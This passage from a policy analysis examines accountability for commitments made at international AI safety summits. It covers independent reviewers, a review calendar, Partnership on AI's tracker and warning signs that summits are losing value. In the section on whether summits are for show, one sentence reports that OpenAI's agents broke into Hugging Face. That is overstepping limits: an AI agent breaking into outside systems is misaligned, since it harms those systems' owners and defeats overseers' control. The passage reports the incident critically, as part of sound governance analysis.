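The host shouldn't choose the reviewer alone. Mistral AI is French, and its framework was due at a summit in Paris. The Technology Innovation Institute belongs to the government of Abu Dhabi, and the Emirates will host in 2028. Either host would have had to embarrass one of its own leading AI developers. Two reviewers from different countries, neither paid by the companies, would be safer. They should publish any disagreement instead of averaging their judgments.

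Outside checks also need more time than the two weeks suggested earlier for reading governments' progress reports. If the ministers' meeting is on 16 November 2027, as in the calendar for a June 2028 summit, the steps could be:

- 21 September: companies and governments submit their reports.
- 19 October: the reviewers send each of them a draft finding to correct.
- 2 November: ministers receive the final findings.
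- 16 November: ministers discuss the promises that are late or in doubt.
- 30 November: the summit staff publish the results.
- 21 May 2028: they publish an update, a month before the leaders meet.

The November publication leaves companies more than six months to fix a problem before the summit. This is probably the strongest incentive a voluntary process can offer, because a company head will want to arrive with good news. Hosts could add another by giving speaking slots only to companies with no overdue promises, but they may be reluctant because famous guests bring attention and investment.

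### Partnership on AI's tracker

Partnership on AI (PAI), a non-profit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups, has tried to fill part of this gap. In *Building Momentum*, published shortly after the New Delhi summit, PAI promised to track past and future summit commitments and to state "exactly where we stand on implementation". It also planned regular online calls, starting in spring 2026, to prepare recommendations for the Swiss hosts.

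In July 2026 Partnership on AI (PAI) announced a Global AI Progress Hub, which *Responsible AI Takes Shape* (PAI, 2026) describes as a public tracker where organisations can share what they are doing and what progress they have made. The hub is useful for self-reports, but it is less than the February plan suggested. An organisation that chooses what to share is unlikely to report that it missed a deadline. To check the Seoul promise, PAI would also need entries for the companies that have sent nothing, and it would have to criticise some of its own members.

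*We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), by PAI's chief executive and the Costa Rican minister Paula Bogantes Zamora, calls for a common UN safety baseline built from existing texts, including the Seoul commitments. If governments agreed on one, they could avoid starting again at every meeting, and a register could record progress against it from year to year.

### Are the summits mostly for show?

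Sceptics have good reasons to think that summits reward announcements more than results. The host and the companies making promises get their publicity on the day. When the promises fall due, a different country is in charge and has its own announcements to make, which is roughly what happened between the Seoul and Paris summits.

At Bletchley, four leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Almost six months later, three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). The following month, companies made a new set of promises at Seoul.

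More meetings could make this worse. If every meeting has to produce an announcement, adding a second one each year will double the number of promises, and staff will be drafting new promises when they should be checking old ones. This is another reason to keep announcements for the annual summit and use the interim meeting for the register.

Velasco and colleagues are more favourable, arguing that regular summits keep participants accountable and have "empowered internal safety teams at AI companies". This is plausible, because a safety team that wants staff or computing power for a new test can point to a public promise with a date, which makes it riskier for managers to refuse. The memo's two Google DeepMind authors may have seen this happen, but the memo gives no example.

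The frameworks show little sign that safety staff gained formal power. Stelling and colleagues scored them on whether they had a senior executive responsible for risk, and the median score was 0%. Only Anthropic described such a role in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audits. Staff can have influence without a title, though, and a framework may not show that influence.

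Events at OpenAI in 2026 are more worrying. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that the company ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had one of the first frameworks, and it received the second-highest score. The case shows that a company can publish a comparatively good framework and still overrule the people who are supposed to apply it. One case can't show that frameworks are useless, and things might have gone worse without one.

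A fair way to test whether safety staff gain influence would be to ask companies for facts that change only if they do. Their reports could include how many people work on severe risks, who can delay a release, and how often that person did so in the past year. Companies may refuse to publish the number of delays, but they could give it to the reviewers.

### Warning signs

Organisers can spot signs that the meetings are losing their value before a full evaluation, and repeated promises are the easiest to check. Duball reports that six companies signed a new voluntary agreement at the White House on 30 September 2026, covering internal controls and independent audits. All six had already signed the Seoul commitments, which included internal accountability and outside testing. The audits go further than Seoul, where companies only had to explain whether outsiders were involved. But the White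 House announced no means of enforcement, and President Trump called the agreement "morally binding". A register would show which parts were new, and organisers could refuse to list the rest again.

Disappearing deadlines are a more serious sign. The commitments companies made in Seoul had a deadline, but the ones they made in New Delhi did not. If the Geneva commitments also lack deadlines, the series will have gone three years without a new company commitment that has one.

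The rank of delegates is easy to track but can be misleading. The United States sent its vice president to Paris and a White House adviser to New Delhi. China sent a vice premier to Paris, then a vice minister and a smaller delegation to New Delhi. IAPS notes that the New Delhi summit fell during the Chinese New Year holiday, which may explain part of the change. Overall attendance by leaders had not collapsed. A fall in rank over two or three meetings among the countries that develop the most advanced AI would be more informative than a single absence.

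Unread expert papers are harder to detect, because delegates rarely admit to not reading them. Finlay writes that the scientists who study AI risks and the diplomats who negotiate about them have no structured way to talk to each other. The organisers of an interim meeting could ask each minister's office to reply to the experts' paper a week before the meeting, stating the office's preferred option and main objection. If only five of 16 offices reply, the paper was too long, too late or about something ministers don't intend to decide. Staff can ring the other 11 to find out which.
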